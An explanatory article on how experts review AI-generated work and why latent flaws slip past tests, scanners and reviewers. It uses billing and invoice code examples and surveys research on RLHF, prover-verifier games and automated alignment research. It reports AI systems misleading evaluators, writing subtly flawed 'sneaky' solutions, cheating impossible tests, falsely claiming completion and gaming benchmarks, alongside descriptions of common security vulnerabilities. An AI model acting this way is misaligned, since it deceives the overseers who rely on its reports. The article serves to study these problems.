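# Expert review of AI-generated work and the detection of latent flaws

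## What is expert review of AI-generated work, and what makes a flaw latent?

Expert review of AI-generated work is the examination of an AI system's output by someone who knows the field well enough to judge whether it is sound. The output might be a program, a mathematical proof, a message to a patient or a research paper. The reviewer accepts it, sends it back for changes or rejects it. Code review is decades old. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, trace it from formal inspection meetings with prescribed roles to today's lighter form, in which a few colleagues comment on a change in their own time. Most of the evidence about review comes from software projects because they keep detailed records of what changed, who approved it and what broke afterwards.

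People can find many flaws without an expert. A *visible flaw* causes a failed test, an error message or a plainly wrong result. A *latent flaw* is a defect that the usual tests and a normal reading do not reveal, and that does harm only later or under particular conditions. The law on the sale of property uses the term similarly, for a fault that a reasonably thorough inspection before purchase could not have uncovered.

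### From request to merge

Suppose a company sells a yearly subscription for $120, and an employee wants the billing system to calculate refunds. The employee writes a short request: customers on a yearly plan should get back the price of their unused months. The employee sends it to a coding agent, an AI system that plans, edits and runs code by itself to complete a task.

According to the code-hosting platform GitHub's documentation, its Copilot cloud agent next researches the repository (the project's store of code), draws up a plan and edits files on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main codebase untouched. It can run the project's tests and linters (programs that flag questionable style and simple mistakes) in a temporary environment. Automatic scans look for known types of vulnerability, passwords and keys left in the code, and outside packages with known security problems.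 The agent tries to fix any problems they find.

The employee can read the diff, the list of added and removed lines, while the work is still on the branch, an option introduced in GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). The next step is a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. By default, the project's automated workflows do not run on the agent's pull request until a person approves the run, because they may have access to secrets. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, in repositories that require approvals, someone other than the employee who asked for the work must approve the pull request.

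Merging a pull request means accepting it into the main codebase, and administrators decide what must happen first. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the main options: a minimum number of approving reviews, approval from the "code owner" of the affected files, and a set of status checks, such as a test run. But a required check satisfies the rule even if the system skipped it, and administrators can bypass the rules unless someone has turned that exception off.

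An approver can also be an AI reviewer, an AI system that reads another's work and reports possible flaws. Since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer has been able to give an approval that counts towards the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files.

### A refund that comes out as zero

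The agent's refund code, in simplified form, could look like this:

```
def refund_due(customer):
    unused_months = 12 - customer.months_used
    return customer.plan.price * unused_months / 12
```

Older code in another file, which the agent had no reason to edit, handles cancellations by moving the customer to a free plan with a price of zero. The agent writes three tests for its new function, and all three pass.

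| Situation | Correct refund | Result of the code | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active customer, no months used | $120 | $120 | Yes |
| Active customer, 3 months used | $90 | $90 | Yes |
| Active customer, 12 months used | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Customer cancels after 3 months, then asks for a refund | $90 | $0 | No |

For the customer in the last row, the function multiplies nine unused months by the price of the free plan, so the refund is zero. Using the price the customer paid would fix this, but the flaw is hard to notice because no error message appears and zero is a normal refund for anyone who has used the full year.

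A test pairs an input with its correct output, and a test suite is a finite list of such pairs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded in 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present, never that they are absent (quoted in University of Washington course slides, 2014). The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* qualifies this. Tests do rule out bugs for the inputs they include, and if a function has few possible inputs, a programmer can try them all. The refund function has only thirteen possible values for the months used, but its result also depends on what happened to the account beforehand, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly.

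The agent may have left out the cancelled customer because it didn't think of one. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, point out that a builder tests the behaviours it had in mind, so its tests tend to miss whatever it overlooked in the code. The agent may also have misread the request, which mentioned "customers on a yearly plan". If it took this to mean customers who are on the plan at the moment of the refund, it could have considered the cancelled customer and written a test that expects $0. The test would pass, but both the code and the test would differ from what the company meant. Sion and April call this problem "consistency is not correctness".

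Tests that a model generates from finished code carry a further risk, which *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines. Every test needs a source for the correct output, and finding one is called the oracle problem. A model that has little besides the code to go on may record what the code does now and treat that as correct. If the code is faulty, the resulting test passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one. Charoosaei and colleagues call such a test "fault-enforcing". In the billing system, it would expect a refund of zero, and a developer who later corrected the function would see the test fail and have to work out whether the test or the function was wrong.

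Coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, does not reveal the flaw here. The three tests run every line of the refund function, so its coverage is 100%. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) distinguishes executing code from verifying its behaviour, and treats coverage as a weak guide to whether a test suite will detect faults.

### What scans and human readers can find

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, works best on flaws with a recognisable pattern. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, gives two examples: buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, and SQL injection, in which a user's input runs as a database command. The guide also lists flaws that are difficult to find automatically, including problems with authentication, access control and the use of cryptography.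 The tools often miss configuration errors because the configuration is not in the code, and they produce many false positives. A scanner has no pattern to match in the refund function, because multiplying a price by a fraction of a year is legitimate code, and a rule that flagged it would also flag much of the billing system.

That leaves the human reader to find the flaw. GitHub warns that its agent's code can appear valid without reflecting what the developer intended, and tells users to review and test the code before merging. How much a reviewer finds depends on where the evidence is. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that reviewers may easily spot an obvious error within the changed lines, but that subtle logical errors and edge cases require a deep understanding of the codebase. The refund diff contains a short, tidy formula, but the line that sets the price to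 zero is in a file outside the diff. A reviewer has to wonder which plan a cancelled customer is on, and then check. Unrelated edits in the same pull request make the reviewer less likely to do so.

OWASP's *Manual Review*, an older wiki page, recommends human reading to find data leaks and resource exhaustion, but lists coverage as a weakness because a person can read only so much code closely. It lists business logic as both a strength and a weakness. These entries are compatible because a reader can check a business rule only if they know it. Reviewers may also be less careful when code passes its tests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it, and reviewers have less time to resist it as the volume of code awaiting review grows.

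### Latent, dormant and silent

Engineers have older terms for hidden faults, and their meanings differ slightly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. The refund fault is dormant until the first customer with a cancelled account requests a refund. It then becomes active, and the company underpays customers. It can still remain latent for months if those customers do not complain and nobody compares the payments with the contracts. Whether a flaw is latent therefore depends on the checks as well as the code. One more test that cancelled an account and then requested a refund would have exposed this flaw before the merge.

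*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separates silent defects, where the code runs and returns a wrong answer without any error, from loud ones, where it raises an error. The refund flaw is silent, but a latent flaw can also be loud. For example, a program that crashes only on 29 February can run for up to about four years with no sign of trouble before the crash makes the flaw obvious.

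### The four outcomes of a review

For any possible flaw, a review can end in four ways.

| | Reviewer reports a flaw | Reviewer reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The flaw is real** | Flaw caught | Flaw missed |
| **There is no flaw** | False alarm | Sound work accepted |

One pull request can produce several of these at once. A reviewer of the refund code might catch a rounding error, raise a false alarm about a correct variable, and miss the cancelled customer. If the team then merges the change, the missed flaw becomes an escaped flaw, which is one that passed review, whether or not anyone has found it since.

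The catch rate is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer finds:

catch rate = flaws caught / (flaws caught + flaws missed)

The catch rate is the share of flaws a reviewer finds, and the miss rate is the share left unfound. A reviewer who finds six flaws out of ten has a catch rate of 60% and a miss rate of 40%. The catch rate does not count false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every line could score 100% and be useless. Any catch rate should therefore be reported with the number of false alarms.

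Missed flaws are harder to count, because on the day of the review an approval of flawed work looks the same as an approval of sound work. Telling them apart requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which flaws the work contains. Experimenters can create ground truth by planting defects, called seeded flaws, to measure or train reviewers. They know which flaws they planted, but the work may contain others, and seeded flaws may not resemble natural ones.

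Project history is another source. Yang and colleagues use bugs that people confirmed and fixed. Reviewers commented on some of these before the merge. Others surfaced afterwards, and the researchers traced each fix back to the pull request that had introduced the bug. They advise against treating reviewers' comments as ground truth without this filtering, because comments include nitpicks that authors accept for social reasons and omit valid points that no reviewer raised. Project history is also incomplete. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of real defects contains only those that maintainers eventually discovered, so researchers can only estimate how many flaws nobody has found.

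### What an expert adds

A specification is a written statement of what the work must do, against which someone can check it. Sion and April use a piece of logic from earlier research on requirements to show how far such a check reaches. Let *R* be what the stakeholders need, *S* the specification, *W* the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run, and *P* the program. Correct development has to meet two conditions:

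*P* ⊨ *S* and *S* ∧ *W* ⊨ *R*

The symbol ⊨ means roughly "guarantees". The program must guarantee what is in the specification, and the specification, together with true assumptions about the environment, must guarantee what people need. Tests written from the specification check only the first condition. Avižienis and colleagues make the same division when they define failure. They say a service fails either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function.

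Judging the second condition takes knowledge that is often not written down in the repository. Part of it is knowledge of purpose. Someone who knows why the company offers refunds knows that "customers on a yearly plan" means everyone who paid for one. Part of it is knowledge of users, who in this example tend to cancel first and ask for their money afterwards. Patel and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in a Python library that accepts a function from its users and calls it while building a class. Many users supplied a generator, whose output a program can read only once. A change in the order of two steps made the library read that output twice, and the second read returned nothing. The new order looks harmless to anyone who does not know what users pass in.

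Experts also remember a system's history. A developer who once worked on cancellations may recall, without opening the file, that the free plan has a price of zero. This memory also helps reviewers recognize technical debt, the later work created by design choices that saved time at first. A reviewer may object to working code because it repeats a shortcut that has already caused the team problems. Experts also know how systems of a given type usually fail. In payment software, connections time out and customers press the button again. Sion and April illustrate this with a payment request that times out and is retried, leaving two recorded transactions instead of one. A tester who has never run a payment system may not think to test a retry. This knowledge helps only if the expert reads the diff carefully.

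People also write code with latent flaws. A contributor to Pytest, a widely used testing tool for Python, changed how it recognises virtual environments, the separate folders in which programmers install packages for one project. The new code looked for Python's standard marker file. It passed its tests and a review, and the maintainers merged it. Twenty-three days later, according to Patel and colleagues, it emerged that environments made with conda, a package manager, lacked the marker, so Pytest was collecting test files from installed packages. The flaw was an unchecked assumption about other people's setups. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) lists unconfirmed assumptions, misunderstandings and omitted edge cases among the bugs in AI-written code that are hard to diagnose, and notes that they resemble human developers' mistakes.

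A count of latent flaws in AI-generated code is not very informative by itself. A fair comparison would be with human work on tasks of similar size and difficulty that has gone through the same tests and review. Both should also have been in use for the same length of time, because flaws that tests and review miss take time to surface.

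## Why can AI output become harder to check as models improve?

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to find. Whether its work is riskier depends on whether one counts the share of flaws that reviewers miss or the total number. Reviewers can catch a smaller share of the flaws while fewer escape overall, because the model makes fewer. But if a team uses the better model to produce more work, more flaws can still escape than before.

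### An illustration

In this hypothetical example, an older and a newer model each produce 100 outputs, with no more than one flaw per output. The same reviewers check both batches and catch 90% of the visible flaws and 10% of the latent ones.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs per 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Visible flaws | 30 | 2 |
| Latent flaws | 10 | 8 |
| Visible flaws caught | 27 | 1.8 |
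| Latent flaws caught | 1 | 0.8 |
| Catch rate | 28 / 40 = 70% | 2.6 / 10 = 26% |
| Escaped flaws | 12 | 7.4 |

The catch rate falls from 70% to 26%, although the reviewers are as skilled as before. Only the mix of flaws has changed. If *q* is the latent share of all flaws, then

catch rate = 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.1*q* = 0.9 − 0.8*q*

and *q* rises from 25% to 80%. A manager who tracked only the catch rate would conclude that review had collapsed, yet escaped flaws fall from 12 to 7.4 per 100 outputs. An approved output is also safer than it was. If reviewers reject every flawed output they catch and raise no false alarms, they approve 72 of the older model's outputs, of which 12 (17%) are flawed, and about 97 of the newer model's, of which 7.4 (8%) are flawed.

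If the team produces three times as much with the newer model, about 22 flaws escape, nearly twice the 12 that escaped with the older one. The break-even point is about 1.6 times the original output, or lower if reviewers catch a smaller share of flaws when they have more to read. At the original output, 7.2 of the newer model's 7.4 escaped flaws are latent, compared with 9 of 12 for the older model. Latent escapes therefore fall by only 20%, so if latent flaws do far more harm than visible ones, judging by total escapes overstates the newer model's advantage.

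These catch rates are made up, but real ones can also be unequal. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

### Tests and self-checks remove the visible flaws first

When a coding agent runs a project's tests and fixes what fails, most of the flaws left in its work are ones the tests could not detect. Training has a similar effect because developers often reward models for passing tests or reaching the right final answer, which reduces the errors these checks detect but does not directly discourage others.

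The best measurements of this effect come from AI checkers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Checkers rejected wrong solutions less often when a stronger model had written them. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder problems do not explain the drop, because the comparison used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once.

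Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it to a well-organised but wrong solution. The share of solutions with surface-level errors fell as the models improved. Checking therefore helped weak and middling models most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between a smaller and a larger Gemma model from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

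These results directly support the selection effect, but they come from models that are now old, working on short problems with known answers, and no human took part. They also compare many writers against a fixed checker, whereas in practice AI checkers improve too. Zhou and colleagues found that models better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, but the gain was small on hard problems, where checking accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65% (chance is 50%).

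### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can also make output harder to check. People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook an error, the flawed answer receives the same reward as a correct one, or a higher reward if the error makes it more persuasive.

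The best-known test of this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), which compared two models, each with about seven billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the question-answering task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Evaluators did not know which version of a model had produced an output.

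| | Programming | Questions, reward model for this task | Questions, general reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that evaluators approved | +14.3 points | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 31.3% → 45.7% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% → 47.9% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. Evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the errors. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the evaluator's first test. After training, some passed all three to five of the tests an evaluator wrote. Wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than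 before, so evaluators relied more on testing and less on reading.

Wen and colleagues had no large collection of human judgements for the programming task, so as a stand-in for human feedback they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They had seen in a pilot study that evaluators relied on a few simple tests. The programming result is also an example of the selection effect, because training against two easy tests produced programs with flaws that easy tests missed. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

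Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the question-answering result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code, reran part of the training, and found that the program had cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to write convincing answers but not correct ones.

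Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full text and switched to a newer base model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Even when they restored the shortened passages, the newer setup did not show reward rising while accuracy fell, so the original effect was fragile. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design because human evaluators also work with limited information, but their paper had not mentioned this.

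Chandna and colleagues' challenge is limited because they reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. The version behind the rise from 42.9% to 58.5% also lacked the passage, but they did not rerun it. For programming, they found a milder problem. About a third of the prompts were cut short, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain that model. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

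There is good evidence that evaluators can become worse at judging a model's work without any change in its correctness, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training causes this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides related evidence using a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common in a test about recommending products. This links approval to misleading language, but the paper does not measure whether a careful reviewer would have caught the errors.

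### Mistakes that do not look human

Reviewers learn where to look for mistakes from the ones their colleagues make. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI systems will make "alien mistakes" that this experience does not cover, even when the mistakes are easy to fix. In the paper's example, an AI agent builds a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could learn from the name that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not check for it.

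This is plausible, but it rests on examples. The survey of AI-written code by Gao and colleagues found that its bugs resemble those of human developers, which suggests that much of a reviewer's experience still applies. Familiar kinds of error can still be hard to see, however. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both human readers and AI checkers were worse at noticing a missing premise in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or a fabrication. The forgotten cancellation in the refund function was a similar omission.

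The AI checkers detected far more omissions when they were told what to look for. They detected 31% with a generic instruction and 79% with one that described the possible types of error, with a false alarm rate of 20% in both cases. An instruction aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the checkers then objected to half of the sound reasoning. If human reviewers respond similarly, an unfamiliar type of mistake would do most of its harm before someone describes it.

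### Longer, denser and more complex work

More capable models can take on larger tasks, and a larger piece of work has more places where a flaw can go unnoticed. Training can also make the same piece of work harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers, not for pleasing or misleading anyone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

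Length alone is a poor measure of how hard AI output is to check, because a short text can leave out steps that an expert would fill in. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models progressively longer opening parts of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often they reached the right answer from each. A high average means that the reasoning includes steps a weaker reader can use. Across 12 models, this average fell somewhat as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.39), and controlling for length hardly changed the result. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote fairly concise reasoning with little repetition but ranked eleventh on this measure.

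Kimi-K2-Thinking was one exception to this tendency, as it was among the most accurate models and ranked first for usable reasoning. The readers were small language models, so the result is weak evidence about human experts.

Volume adds to the difficulty even when each piece is readable, because reviewers have less time for each one and their attention lapses.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer is most useful when they overlook different things from the first. Two instances of the same model have the same weights and training, so if one misses a case while writing code, the other may miss it while checking. Using different models helps only partly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews matched just 56.7% of the planted errors.

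Kirchner and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models to check other models. A checker as large as the model it was checking did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, but some much smaller checkers did. They suspect that a model can more easily predict the mistakes of a checker that resembles it, though they cannot rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

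### The argument about automated alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, combine these mechanisms into an argument about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Under one proposal, AI agents would do this research, and each generation would gather the evidence that the next is safe. The final product would be an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves and are not sabotaging it.

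Tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Fuzziness alone is not enough, since people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even though they would struggle to write down the rule.

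Alignment research contains many such tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system. Work that looks crisp can also involve fuzzy decisions. An agent that writes code to search for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for. The refund function also looked like a crisp task, but someone had to decide which customers counted as being "on a yearly plan".

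In this argument, a false assessment can arise in two ways. First, individual pieces of research may contain errors that reviewers miss, for the reasons already described. Second, every paper may be sound within its stated uncertainty, but someone may combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not scheming. Together they look convincing, but the combined evidence is weaker if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave.

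Correlated errors can make it much more likely that a whole set of papers is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten also rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and its being false would invalidate them all, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. A reviewer who read each paper separately might find nothing to correct, because the mistake lies in treating the papers as independent. Correlations can come from the agents' common training, the human reviewers' shared biases, or common methods, and some will be unknown.

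Finally, in most fields, later experiments and practical use expose earlier mistakes. Physicists, for example, eventually abandoned the luminiferous ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Bowkis and colleagues warn that errors which most other fields would eventually correct could be catastrophic in alignment, because an overconfident safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone had a chance to correct the mistake. The conclusion applies less fully to most software, which gets feedback after release, even if slowly. The Pytest flaw, for instance, came to light within 23 days.

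### Which steps rest on data

There is direct evidence that current AI systems produce faulty work and misreport it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. But these tasks were impossible by design, and they acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

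There is much less evidence for the claim that AI errors are harder to spot than human ones. Zhou and colleagues compared stronger models with weaker ones, and Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training. Neither compared AI work with human work of similar quality, and Bowkis and colleagues present no such comparison for alignment research.

The danger of combining correlated evidence follows from probability theory, but its size is unknown. How strongly the uncertainties of ten research papers are correlated can't be inferred from shared errors on short test problems. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring parts of this, for instance by testing how well agents predict sets of correlated events, and by having one team hide errors in a body of research while another searches for them.

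### When checking is easier than producing

An old reply to such worries is that checking a solution often takes less skill than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. If this held generally, reviewers could check the work of systems more capable than themselves.

Checking work is easier than producing it when the work comes with something that settles the question, as the factors do, but much expert work does not. One counterexample proves that the refund function is wrong, but confirming that it is right means considering every relevant account history, which may be harder than writing three lines of code. Zhou and colleagues also found that AI checkers often lost the advantage of checking by solving the problem again and comparing answers. On hard problems, the checker's own answer contained a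 mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution.

### Training models to write checkable work

Another reply is to make ease of checking part of the training. Kirchner and colleagues used a *prover-verifier game*, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller one (the verifier) estimates whether they are correct. Write π(*x*) for the prover's solution to problem *x*, and *v* for the verifier's verdict, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject. The ideal result has two properties:

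- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, π(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for any prover π′ of the same type, if π′(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

Training can only approximate this. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover, rewarding it for convincing, correct solutions in a "helpful" role and for convincing, incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. They used the sneaky solutions to train the next verifier.

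Over the rounds, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although only the small verifier had influenced them. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. The flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and people judged those solutions less accurately, though that finding comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

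Making solutions more legible reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". The helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by training two models. A solver learns only to be correct, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the answer. In their experiment, the solver reached 57.0% accuracy and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%.

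This keeps the accuracy, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so it is uncertain whether it also keeps the legibility. A translator also creates a new risk, because when the solver is wrong, a faithful translation presents the wrong answer clearly. Their training reward addresses this by penalising convincing translations of incorrect solutions, which requires knowing the correct answers during training. Both studies used grade-school mathematics, where such answers exist. For a large code change or a research paper, someone would first have to supply them.

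### Letting benchmarks judge

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, is the most direct answer to Bowkis and colleagues. It accepts that flawed human judgement can let errors through, and proposes judging results by benchmarks where good ones exist. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and leaking private information.

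For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks whose test questions they could not see. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely, and separate tests ruled out methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the leading method outperformed the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that the agents tuned on only one benchmark did not generalise.

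Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Still, the agents produced useful methods without a person having to judge each one by reading it.

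This process still depends on human judgement, because people choose and validate the benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade answers. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, usually an agent rerunning the same method to get a lucky score, and none of these became a reported result. But the monitor that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

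The test of general abilities shows how an objective check can miss a flaw. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, it could reliably detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The instruction-following score fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. Any one of these drops could have been noise, but drops in all ten runs are unlikely to be due to chance.

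## Which security vulnerabilities survive in code that works?

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owners meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's data. Many vulnerabilities are latent because the software works as intended for ordinary users. They are easier to study than most latent flaws because researchers can attack the finished program and record whether the attack works, without relying on a reviewer's opinion.

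### An invoice that any customer can read

Suppose the company from the refund example asks a coding agent to let customers view their invoices online. The agent writes an endpoint, an address at which a web application answers requests. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```
def get_invoice(user, invoice_number):
    if not user.logged_in:
        return error(401)    # "please log in"
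    invoice = database.find_invoice(invoice_number)
    if invoice is None:
        return error(404)    # "not found"
    return invoice
```

Invoice 1041 belongs to Anna and invoice 1042 belongs to Ben.

| Request | Correct response | Response of the code | In the test suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna asks for invoice 1041 | Invoice 1041 | Invoice 1041 | Yes |
| Anna asks for an invoice that does not exist | "Not found" | "Not found" | Yes |
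| Someone who has not logged in asks for invoice 1041 | "Please log in" | "Please log in" | Yes |
| Anna asks for invoice 1042 | "Not found" | Ben's invoice | No |

The function checks that Anna has logged in, but never checks who owns the invoice. She can change one digit in the address and read Ben's, and a short program could download every invoice the company has ever issued. The repair is one extra condition:

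```
    if invoice is None or invoice.owner != user.id:
        return error(404)
```

Giving the same error in both cases also keeps Anna from learning which invoice numbers exist.

The rule about invoices has two halves. For every user *u* and invoice *i*:

- **Function:** if *u* owns *i*, then *u* can read *i*.
- **Security:** if *u* can read *i*, then *u* owns *i*.

Functional tests check that customers can see their own invoices, usually by trying a few typical customers. An endpoint that shows every invoice to everybody passes these tests. The security requirement is that customers can't see anyone else's invoices, and it must hold for every user and every invoice, including for requests that no ordinary customer would send. An endpoint that refuses every request meets this requirement, so a security score means little unless the code also works.

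As with the refund error, one more test would expose the flaw if someone thought of it. Scanners are little help with access control. The flaw may also stay hidden longer than the refund error, because Ben has no sign that Anna has read his invoice.

### Other flaws that pass functional tests

Code that doesn't validate its input accepts data it should reject. For example, an import feature may unpack ordinary archives correctly but let a specially made archive write files outside its folder. Adding a check can break the feature. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, describe a function that stores a value supplied by the user in the header of a web response. A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, stored the value unchecked in all five attempts, so an attacker could add a line break and insert extra header lines. When the model also received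 descriptions of relevant weaknesses, it blocked the line breaks, but in four of five attempts it also rejected valid lists of languages.

A weak default is an unsafe setting that applies unless the programmer chooses another. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. The model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It used the library's standard loader, which lets the uploaded file determine what kinds of object the program creates. This is a well-known way for attackers to run their own code. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed an unrelated bug. Its service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader and passed both sets of tests.

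Secrets can leak through source code, logs and replies to users. An agent may write an access key directly into a file, where anyone who can read the repository can copy it. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) recounts how an early version of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, served its error log at an address that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Response times can leak information too. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote the password check in Django, a web framework. If an account had no usable password, the new code returned at once instead of running the usual slow calculation. An attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist.

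Dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on, can also introduce vulnerabilities. A model may invent a plausible package name. Installation fails if no such package exists, which makes the flaw visible, but if an attacker has registered the name, the package installs normally and the flaw is latent. A model may also choose an old version of a real package in which researchers have found a vulnerability since the model's training data was collected. The old version works as well as the new one, so functional tests pass.

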